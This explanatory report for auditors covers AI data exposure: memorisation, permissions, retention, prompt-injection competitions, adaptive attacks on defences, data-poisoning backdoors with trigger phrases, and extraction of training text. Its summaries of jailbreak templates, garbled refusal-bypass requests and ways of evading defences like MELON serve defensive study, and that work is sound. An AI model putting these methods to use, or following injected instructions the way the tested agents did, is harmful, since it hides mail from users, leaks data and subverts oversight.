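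More examples of the same kind reduce the need to memorise. With three records for Harlow, the model could usually identify the typing error from the two correct records and discard it. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, calculated how quickly the requirement falls in several tasks. A model with *n* examples of a kind must retain about *d*/*n* bits about those particular examples in one task, but only about *d*/4^*n* in another. If *d* is a million, and ignoring constant factors, ten examples reduce the requirement to about 100,000 bits in the first task and about one bit in the second.

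This measure leaves out anything that is true of the supplier in general, such as Harlow's correct account number. A password repeated across many documents might therefore count as general knowledge, even though it is secret.

A model's size also limits how much it can memorise. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models and estimated that each could store about 3.6 bits per parameter (one of the numbers that make up its weights). The models memorised data until they reached this limit. When trained on more data than they could store, they memorised less about individual examples and relied more on general patterns.

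At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size whose training text took up about 7 terabytes, so the model could have memorised only around 0.05% of that text. It is therefore unlikely to have memorised the average document, but it could still have memorised a particular secret. A random ten-digit phone number contains about 33 bits, which would fit in the capacity of ten parameters.

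Other researchers dispute that memorisation is necessary. Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, study a class of mathematical problems in which earlier work had found that every accurate learner must memorise. They compress the finished model at random into far fewer dimensions, add noise and expand it again. The new model has nearly the same gap between its performance on training data and on new data, but no attacker can reliably tell which examples it learned from. They say this doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, because their model's numbers can exceed the limits the theorem assumes. The problems they analyse are also much simpler than training a language model.

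The evidence from real data is mixed. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports experiments on images and text that support Feldman's theory, but says it is unclear how far the theoretical results extend to typical datasets. Limiting memorisation also has a drawback. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that a model without enough capacity for rare facts will make some up.

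An auditor therefore can't use the theory to determine whether a given model has memorised a given contract, but the theory does suggest where the risk is highest. If a company fine-tunes a model on a few hundred contracts, many clauses will appear only once, which is close to the situation in the proofs. The auditor should treat that model as another copy of the contracts unless there is good evidence that it hasn't memorised them. That evidence could include the use of differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any one example. *VaultGemma* (2025) found no detectable memorisation in a model trained this way.

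### Wider access without a leak

An assistant can expose data to the wrong employees even if nobody attacks it and the model has memorised nothing. This can happen when the assistant reads the company's files through a service account, which belongs to a piece of software instead of a person. Using one service account is simpler than setting up separate access for each employee. To be useful to everyone, the account has to be able to read whatever any employee might need, so it can usually read more than any one employee can.

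Suppose the service account can open the personnel files but the purchasing clerk can't. If the clerk asks the assistant about a colleague's sick leave, the file system receives a permitted request from the service account and returns the file. Telling the assistant in the system prompt to respect each employee's permissions is weak protection, because the model might not follow the instruction. A stronger design searches with the employee's own permissions, as Microsoft says Copilot does, or removes passages the employee isn't allowed to read before they enter the context. If the retrieval store keeps its own copy of the permissions, it also has to update them when someone changes jobs.

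Limiting the assistant to the employee's own permissions doesn't protect sensitive data when those permissions are too broad. A payroll folder that somebody left open to all staff may have gone unnoticed for years because nobody knew where to look. Once the assistant has indexed the folder, an employee who asks what managers earn may get the answer with a link to the file, even though no access rule has changed.

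The same thing happens with public information. Mireshghallah and Li describe how ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. Anyone could have read that comment, but few people would have found it. Some websites ask for a pet's name as a security question.

Mohammed Aboul-Magd of the technology company SandboxAQ told The National in 2026 that the permissions people grant an assistant expose them far more than their conversations with it do. This is the opinion of someone in the security business, but it fits both of these cases. An auditor can check for them by signing in as an ordinary employee and asking the assistant for information the employee shouldn't see. If the assistant supplies it, the auditor has to find out whether the service account or the file permissions are at fault, because the repairs are different.

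### Who can read a request on its way

A request to a model may pass through several companies' computers. Encryption protects it between one computer and the next, but any service that needs to read or change the request has to decrypt it first. *AEX* (2026), which proposes signed records of how a request and its answer change along the way, lists gateways, programs that insert default settings or policy text, logging tools and outside intermediaries among the services that may be involved.

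One such intermediary is a router, which connects a customer's software to several model providers. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) explains that developers use routers to manage credentials, cut costs and switch models if one fails. The customer signs in to the router, which signs in to the provider with its own account. The router therefore holds every prompt, answer and tool result in clear text while it handles the request, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out. This access is normal for a router, but it also lets a dishonest one alter a command before an agent runs it.

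The purchasing clerk's request might go through the company's own gateway, a router and a network company before it reaches the model. For requests to its US and European addresses, OpenAI uses the network company Cloudflare, which decrypts the traffic within the chosen region. If the model then calls an outside tool, the tool supplier's retention rules apply to the data. So a company can have a zero data retention agreement with OpenAI while the router it uses keeps a copy of every prompt.

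Zero data retention can also move data back to the customer. A provider that stores no conversation history needs the customer's software to send the history again with each request. This includes the model's intermediate reasoning, which providers don't want customers to read or alter. According to TechTalks' *The silent data leak hidden inside encrypted reasoning traces* (2026), providers therefore encrypt it before sending it to the customer. If the customer's software logs everything it receives, the customer will store material it can't inspect.

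An auditor needs a list of every point where someone decrypts the request, with the logging and retention settings at each. The provider's contract covers only some of these points.

### Ways to reduce the exposure

The simplest defence is data minimisation, which means collecting and passing on no more than the task requires. The office assistant could copy two clauses into the context instead of the whole contract, and its mail credential could cover one shared inbox instead of everyone's. This protects against dishonest staff, hackers and court orders, because the system can't expose data it never held. But someone has to predict what each task will need, and an assistant without the right clause may give a wrong answer.

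Deleting data quickly limits how much a break-in can expose at any one time. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it won't keep prompts or answers after processing them, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. However, OpenAI's rules let it withdraw this option for particular models and customers after giving notice.

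Keeping some data can help providers detect an attacker, who may try hundreds of slight variations of a prompt that each look harmless alone. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gave this reason for requiring 30 days' retention for its most capable models, even for customers who otherwise had zero data retention. Anthropic said its staff could read the stored text only in limited circumstances, such as after an automated warning, and that a tamper-proof log would record each access.

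In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Metz (2026) reported that by November, Anthropic's business customers could now keep the 30-day record in their own cloud storage and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the record for signs of attack and alerts both Anthropic and the customer, but Anthropic can't read the text. OpenAI is testing a similar arrangement. Either way, the record still exists, so an auditor who reads "zero data retention" in a contract should ask whether the customer is now storing the data, and how securely.

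A company can avoid both the outside model provider and any router by running a model on its own computers. This may suit a hospital or law firm whose records must stay on the premises. But the company still has its own logs, retrieval store and overly broad permissions, and it must also maintain and protect the model server.

One compromise is a hardware-protected enclave, an area of a computer that shields a program and its data even from the people who operate the machine. The enclave can produce an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which program is running. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running routers in enclaves, so that a customer could check the attestation before sending anything. But the model provider would still see the request unless the model ran in an enclave too. According to Metz, OpenAI is in the early stages of testing "private inference", which would hide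 prompts from the company even during processing.

An attestation identifies the program but doesn't prove that it is harmless. Someone still has to read the code and confirm that it doesn't send out copies of the data. Enclaves also don't prevent prompt injection, because a hostile email enters the enclave along with the legitimate mail.

Leaving the data with one large provider may also have security advantages. The Atlantic Council found that established measures such as access controls, monitoring and encryption can handle many of the risks to AI data. A large provider can afford specialists to run these measures around the clock, whereas a small firm may have only one administrator, who also has other duties. If a hundred such firms each set up their own model server, some will probably make a mistake that the provider would have avoided.

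On the other hand, a provider's mistake or a legal order can affect all hundred firms at once. The 2025 order against OpenAI covered consumers who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Which arrangement is safer depends on how well the particular firm and provider run their systems, so an auditor should compare the two directly. Even the best provider can't correct the customer's own file permissions, so someone at the company still has to restrict access to the payroll folder.

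## Experiments in which attackers try to manipulate AI systems

Tight file permissions limit what an office assistant can expose, but an assistant that follows a stranger's instructions can still do harm within those permissions. The inseparability theorem rules out a guarantee against this but does not show how often it happens, so researchers have to measure the failure rate by attacking the systems. They give people or programs a goal, such as getting an agent to leak a file, and calculate the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that reach the goal. The rate depends on the model, who is attacking, how many attempts they get and what the organisers count as success.

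### The 2026 indirect injection competition

Some of the most detailed evidence on indirect prompt injection comes from a three-week competition whose results appeared in March 2026. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Gray Swan, which tests AI models and sells protection for them, ran the competition. The UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it, and the prizes totaled $40,000.

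The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In 18 of them the agent used tools for jobs such as shopping or healthcare, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a computer through the screen. Each scenario began with a user asking for something harmless. The participant, acting as the attacker, then filled a gap that the organisers had left in a text an outsider could have written, such as an email, a code comment or an advert on a web page. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to check for urgent emails. The participant had to write text in what looked like a marketing email that would get the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

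Most attacks also had to stay hidden from the user. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model graded the agent's final answer for signs that something had gone wrong. Thirty-two scenarios used both checks, seven used only the check on the action, and two used only the check on the answer. Concealment matters because users tend to read the answer and skip the long record of tool calls. In the email scenario, the user would get an ordinary-looking summary and miss the deadline.

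Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Despite the low rate for Opus 4.5, participants found at least one working attack on it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so participants were still finding working attacks at about the same rate when the competition ended.

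Dziemian and colleagues call their attack success rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, in which the attacker plants one text and the agent responds once. Participants had advantages that real attackers rarely have. They could read the whole conversation before writing their text, they knew exactly which action the agent had to take, and they could see which tools it had already used. The organisers also asked developers to switch off the filters that some normally run around their models.

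Calling the rate an "upper bound" is too strong in one respect, because it is an average over everyone who took part, including beginners, and counts every trial run as an attempt. A small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, so an expert working alone might well have beaten the average. The prizes also came to less than $90 per participant, and a criminal trying to get into a company's payment system would have reason to try harder. Gray Swan has since raised the prizes to $300,000 for the version that began in October, as Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

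Dziemian and colleagues also tested how well attacks carry over from one model to another by rerunning 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on all the models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which presented the situation to the model as a simulation, succeeded with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An auditor who tests a system only with attacks that work on weak models will therefore overestimate its security, and a company can't assume that attackers will have to develop new attacks for its product.

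More capable models were not reliably safer. Attacks tended to succeed less often against models that scored higher on a hard science test, but the correlation was only −0.31, which could easily be chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on the test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues attribute most of the variation to how each developer trains its models.

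In an earlier and much larger Gray Swan competition, held in March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and more than 60,000 succeeded (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*). Every model failed at least once on every kind of misbehaviour tested. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%, which helps to explain why later work concentrated on indirect attacks. The UK institute sponsored this competition too, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

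These two competitions can't show whether models became more resistant to indirect injection between 2025 and 2026. The reported success rate fell from 27.1% to about 3%, but Zou and colleagues divided successes by the number of user sessions, while Dziemian and colleagues divided them by the number of attempts. Counted per attempt, the rate for the whole 2025 competition was about 3.4%, almost the same as in 2026. The scenarios also differed, and in 2025 the attacks did not have to be hidden from the user.

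### Defences against attackers who adapt

Companies often protect a model with a defence such as a filter or a special set of instructions. The developers of the defence usually test it on a fixed list of known attacks, but a determined attacker would be adaptive, changing the attack based on how the defence responds.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tried adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

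Nasr and colleagues' automated attacks all work in a loop. A program proposes attack texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results and uses the best texts to write the next batch. In one version, a language model rewrites the most promising texts. In another, reinforcement learning (training by reward) improves the attacking model itself. They also held an online competition with more than 500 human attackers. The table gives results for some of the defences against prompt injection.

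| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to pay special attention to it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate filter looks for attacks | Above 90% |
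| PIGuard | A separate filter looks for attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a harmless task and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

In the same experiments, fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and the reported rate against MetaSecAlign was 2%. These rates were accurate but applied only to attackers who never changed their approach.

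Attackers can exploit knowledge of how a defence works. The defence MELON runs the model a second time on the same text, with a harmless task in place of the user's. If the model makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON treats the text as containing malicious instructions. An automated attacker evaded this check by writing instructions that applied only during the user's real task, so the second run showed no sign of the attack. Attacks on filters often succeeded because they did not resemble attacks. One presented the harmful action as a routine step required by company policy, and a filter that blocked such text would also block much ordinary office mail.

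Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker unusual advantages. They set no practical limit on computing power, and when attacking the filters, their program received the filter's confidence score for each decision. An outsider sending emails to a company would get far less feedback. They tested each defence on its own, except in some trials that combined several filters, and the attacks still got through those. They accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. The results don't show that these defences are worthless, but an auditor should disregard a supplier's near-zero attack success rate if it comes from testing against a fixed list of attacks.

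Human attackers still did better than the programs. On a selected group of scenarios, the search program succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. However, developers can repeat automated attacks on every new model. OpenAI has an automated attacker called GPT-Red, and Gray Swan trains one called Shade on data from its competitions, according to Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. If a developer trains a model to withstand the developer's own automated attacker, that attacker's later failures are weak evidence that other attackers would fail.

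### How newer models perform

Repeating the same kind of test on successive models gives a better idea of progress than comparing different competitions. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from November 2025 on a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks. Against Opus 4.5, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with 100.

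If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 38% of the time, and at least one of 100 would succeed 99% of the time. The measured rates rise more slowly, probably because some scenarios are easy to break and others resist almost every attack. An auditor who needs the rate for 100 attempts therefore has to measure it rather than calculate it from the rate for one.

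By April 2026, the attack success rate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had fallen to 0.1% for one attempt and stayed near zero after 100. These figures come from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, hugobowne's summary of the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks. The improvement was large, but the benchmark came from the 2025 competition, so its attacks were about a year old and developers had had time to learn from them.

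Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from a newer benchmark with newer attacks, published in Anthropic's July system card for Claude Opus 5. A single prompt injection attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The rate within 15 attempts was 5.5% for Anthropic's previous Opus model, 16.5% for Muse Spark (the best model from another developer on this test), and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

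Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as an agent that uses a web browser. The Space Lab reports that 3.70% of attacks succeeded against the model alone. With Anthropic's additional safeguards, none succeeded in 129 scenarios. One safeguard looks for injections in what the model reads, and another reviews risky actions before the agent carries them out. Customers who use the model through another company's software may not get these safeguards. Anthropic chose both the attacks and the safeguards, and in experiments by Nasr and colleagues, adaptive attackers did well against filters. In September, Anthropic described its next model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust yet on an outside benchmark for indirect injection.

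OpenAI's published results show that GPT-6 Sol resisted direct attacks more often than indirect ones. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks on how it prioritizes instructions, but 97.13% of indirect ones. About one direct attack in 10,000 succeeded, compared with about one indirect attack in 35. Comparing these figures with Anthropic's would require both companies to use the same attacks and allow the same number of attempts.

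Gray Swan began publishing such comparisons in December 2026. According to iAfrica, Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted indirect injection best: attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time. Gemini 4 Carbon followed at 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the worst result, at 94.3%. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

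Nemotron also did worst in Gray Swan's public contest in November, but its rate there was only 11.4%. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the contest results per attempt, and the best model, GPT-6.1 Terra, had a rate of 0.3%. The contest and the benchmark used different attacks, but the number of attempts could account for most of the difference between Nemotron's two rates, because an independent 11.4% chance per attempt gives an 84% chance of at least one success within 15 attempts.

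Nemotron is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it. According to the tracker, such models were generally easier to manipulate. A company that runs one on its own computers to keep its data away from outside providers may therefore end up with an assistant that is easier to hijack. The company would also have to supply its own filters.

### One message or a whole conversation

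Most of these tests give the attacker one message or one planted text at a time. But a user trying to jailbreak a model can keep talking to it, rephrasing a request after a refusal or leading up to the request gradually.

In May 2026, the networking company Cisco published a study of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. The study tested them with 30,090 single prompts and 1,456 longer conversations containing 6,986 prompts, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. Single-prompt attacks succeeded between 2% and 65% of the time, depending on the model, and attacks through longer conversations succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time. The models also ranked differently on the two kinds of attack.

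| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Among these five, Nova Micro goes from last place to third, and Opus 4.6 takes the lead from GPT-5.4. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that another Amazon model, Nova 2 Lite, had the study's lowest rate for conversations, about 8%, although it had done relatively badly on single prompts. A company choosing a model on single-prompt scores alone would probably have rejected it.

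Cisco's explanation is that real attackers persist, so only tests with conversations reflect what they can do. The Amazon results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. An attacker allowed several messages can always stop after the first, so extra messages can't make a good attacker less successful. If attacks on Nova Micro succeeded less often in conversations, the conversations must have contained different or weaker attacks than the single prompts. The choice of attacks may also explain part of the difference for the other models, and the study doesn't isolate the effect of persistence.

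When Cisco's researchers turned on reasoning for Grok 4.1 Fast, so that the model worked through the problem before answering, the rate of successful attacks in conversations fell from 88.3% to 43.5%. Zou and colleagues had found little or no benefit from reasoning in several models in 2025, so an auditor shouldn't assume that it always helps and should test the settings that the company uses.

Cisco tested the models without outside protection and concluded that companies need filters and monitoring around them. Cisco sells such products, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Still, the rates come from a large number of trials, and the advice to test with conversations makes sense regardless of Cisco's interest.

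### Who runs and pays for the tests

Gray Swan contributed to much of this evidence, so its independence matters. Gray Swan (2026) states that it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. But it sells testing to the companies it ranks. In a funding announcement in May, Gray Swan named Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among the companies that use its services, and said that 11 recent system cards cite its work. Its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to Forbes BiH.

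The rankings don't show obvious favouritism. Nvidia helped develop 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks, but its model came last on prompt injection. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse than Anthropic's models in July. A company that depends on AI developers for business may still be slow to publish a benchmark that makes all of them look bad. But it also profits if customers believe that models need extra protection, which would encourage it to publish one.

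Developers may also gain an advantage by taking part. Anthropic proposed the 2026 competition, and its models did best in it. Afterwards, the participating developers received the attacks on their own models and on open models. Training on these attacks makes users safer, but if a later benchmark draws on the same competition, a developer that did so may score better than it would against new attacks. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private to keep them out of training data, but this doesn't help with attacks that developers have already received.

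An auditor can't remove testers' interests, but can check whether testers with different interests got similar results. A low rate of successful attacks in a developer's system card deserves more weight if an outside tester using its own attacks found a similar rate.

### Poisoned training data

The attacks described so far take place after training, whereas data poisoning happens before it. Researchers used to describe the attacker's task as controlling a certain percentage of the training data. On that view, larger models should be harder to poison because they train on more text, so the attacker would have to plant more poisoned text.

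In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other organisations published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which tested attacks that plant documents in a model's training data. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the trained model produced gibberish whenever it saw the trigger and otherwise behaved normally.

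The attack worked on every size of model with 250 documents, but did not work reliably with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no noticeable protection. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of its training text. An attacker could write 250 web pages in a few days, whereas 0.1% of the training text would be hundreds of millions of words.

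Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning data so that a trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share of the data, so a company that fine-tunes a model on customers' messages can't rely on a large number of honest messages to protect it. Further training weakened the gibberish backdoor. About a hundred examples in which the model ignored the trigger had a clear effect, and about 2,000 nearly removed it. This remedy is limited, however, because a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't write such examples deliberately.

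The experiments leave large gaps. The models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and nobody has shown publicly that the number of documents needed stays at 250 for those. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that would annoy users more than harm them. A backdoor that made an agent send files to a particular address, and survived all of a developer's later training, might need many more documents or might not work at all. Souly and colleagues also put the documents straight into the training data, while a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's selection and filtering.

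A supplier's estimate that only a small share of its data came from untrusted sources is poor evidence of safety. A collection in which 99.99% of the documents come from trusted sources can still contain several thousand that don't. Auditors can learn more by asking which outsiders could have added text and whether the supplier can trace a document back to its source.

### From experiments to real systems

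Experimenters decide how many attacks take place, so their results can't show how often attacks occur elsewhere. Suppose the office assistant follows one hostile email in 500, which is Opus 5's single-attempt rate on the benchmark. If the company receives ten such emails a year, it has about a 2% chance of an incident that year, but if it receives 10,000, it should expect about 20 incidents. The company has to get the number of hostile emails from its own mail records or from measurements of services in use.

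The harm from a successful attack depends on the system around the model. Gray Swan's judges gave the same credit for hiding an email about a deadline as for inserting a backdoor into a company's code. In a real company, hiding the email might do no harm because a colleague also received it, or it might lose the company a major contract. An agent that is easy to manipulate but can only read public web pages may be less dangerous than one that is rarely manipulated successfully but can make payments.

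The choice of tasks also affects the rate. In *ENT-IPI Bench*, Cohen and Simon Segal (2026) tested eight leading models as agents in 147 office scenarios from seven industries, and every model failed in most scenarios. The researchers work for Alice, which sells AI security, and may have chosen scenarios they expected to be hard. Gray Swan's low rates also come from selected scenarios. Neither set is a sample of what a particular company does, so an auditor who wants to know how a purchasing assistant handles suppliers' emails will have to test it with such emails.

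Experiments can include only attacks that someone has already thought of. Kolter told reporters in December 2026 that attackers had begun to use long passages resembling computer code, which models mistake for genuine instructions, according to iAfrica. A model that had passed every test from 2025 might never have been tested against one. Gemini 4 Carbon came second in Gray Swan's ranking that month, but *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, includes successful attacks on it during long office tasks such as analysing a portfolio of bonds. PromptArmor says its benchmark is the only one known to have broken the model. Gray Swan's 2.5% figure shows that this isn't quite true, but PromptArmor based its attacks on methods its staff had found in real incidents and products, and an earlier list of attacks would have missed some of them.

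## Experiments in which attackers try to extract data

An attacker may be able to get a company's data without hijacking an agent, by questioning the AI system or watching its network traffic. Researchers have tried such attacks on most of the places where AI systems keep data. The results are harder to score than those of attacks on agents. Researchers can check whether a hijacked agent sent an email, but a model can invent a convincing contract clause, so they have to show that the extracted text is real.

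### Text from the model's weights

In 2021, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues published the first well-known attack of this kind in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They generated a large amount of text with OpenAI's GPT-2 and looked for passages copied from its training data. They found software licences and program code, but also people's personal details.

In the standard test since then, the tester gives the model 50 tokens of known training text and checks whether it continues with the next 50 exactly. This rarely works on chatbots, which tend to reply to a text instead of continuing it. In 2023, a team led by Milad Nasr got round this by asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word endlessly, after which it sometimes began to produce training text. The longest exact passage was slightly over 4,000 characters, according to *Extracting books from production language models*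 (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026).

Later researchers tried to extract whole books. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, gave Meta's open model Llama 3 70B the first 500 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, and the model reproduced almost the entire book. They had less success with other books and did best with popular ones, probably because the training data contained many copies. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found similarly large differences across 200 books. Llama 3.1 70B appeared to have memorised most of the text of several books, while most models had memorised little of others.

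Ahmed and colleagues then attacked four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue the text exactly. If a model refused, they tried up to 10,000 randomly garbled versions of the request. Once a model started, they kept asking for more without supplying more of the book's text. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and came in the right order. The table gives their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

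| Model | Garbled requests needed | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

These are the best runs, with settings chosen separately for each model, so they can't be used to rank the models. Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised most of the 13 books, but most experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book. As a check, the researchers tested a novel published after all four models had finished training, and none of the models could continue it.

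The safeguards were often easy to avoid. Claude stopped refusing when the researchers asked for shorter pieces. GPT-4.1 refused to go beyond the first chapter but sometimes accepted the same request later. All four models are now several generations old, so the percentages don't apply to current products.

Models can also leak program code. OpenAI retracted SWE-Bench Verified, a test of programming ability, after leading models reproduced its reference solutions nearly word for word, according to *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026).

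A famous novel is a much easier target than a supplier's contract, because the training data may contain hundreds of copies of the novel and the attacker can look up its opening words. These experiments show that safeguards on commercial models can fail, but they provide little evidence of how often attackers could extract a document that appears only once in the training data.

### Telling recovered text from plausible text

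When Ahmed and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to continue *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote a scene with the right characters and events, but none of it counted as text from the book. A reader without the book to check could easily have mistaken the scene for leaked text.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, propose comparing the suspected training text with similar text that the model cannot have memorised. They gave the open model OLMo 2 32B the openings of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, half from before the end of its training and half from afterwards. The model continued 7.54% of the older passages correctly for ten tokens, but it also did so for about 1.84% of the newer ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was good guessing. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so a match of that length is much better evidence of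 memorisation.

The comparison also gives a way to judge a single passage. The tester scores the passage by how probable the model finds it, scores *N* comparable passages from outside the training data in the same way, and calculates

*p* = (1 + number of outside passages that score at least as high) / (*N* + 1)

Suppose an auditor compares one clause of a contract with 99 clauses from similar contracts signed after training. If none scores as high, *p* is 1/100, and a clause from outside the training data would get this result at most 1% of the time. This holds only if the 99 clauses are comparable to the one being tested.

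Short secrets can still count as evidence if they are random. A model that was never trained on Harlow's eight-digit account number would guess it about once in 100 million attempts. If the prompt didn't contain the number and the model gives it correctly on the first attempt, the model is very unlikely to have guessed it.

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 books that were not in the fine-tuning data. They report recovering as much as 85–90% of a book, even when they fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels and tested on other authors' books.

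Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, considers this figure invalid. The figure counts every run of five words that matches any part of the book in any of 100 attempts per excerpt. The summaries also contain names, events and sometimes phrases from the book, so a capable model could produce some of the author's wording by following the instructions. Cooper says the same procedure should have been run on books published after training, where every match would be a false positive. Liu and colleagues compared the test books with unrelated books and report far fewer chance matches, but this comparison doesn't measure how much the summaries revealed.

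Liu and colleagues' breakdown by length partly supports each side. In the tests on other authors, runs of five to nine words made up 77% of the matched text. Runs of 50 words or more made up 5.6%, or about 3% of an average book. For GPT-4o and *Coraline*, however, runs of that length covered 69% of the book. The longest passage in the study exceeded 460 words. Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine.

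The 85–90% figure is therefore too weak for an auditor to rely on, but fine-tuning can clearly bring back text that a model had stopped producing. Liu and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta publishes both with and without its chat training. The version without chat training reproduced a lot of book text, while the chat version reproduced very little until fine-tuning restored most of it. So a chatbot's refusal to recite a document is poor evidence that its weights don't contain the document.

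A model can also memorise text that is impractical to extract. By Cooper and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker making 100,000 attempts per passage could expect to extract only 12.3% of the book word for word. To extract a passage at the lowest probabilities that still indicated memorisation, the attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second.

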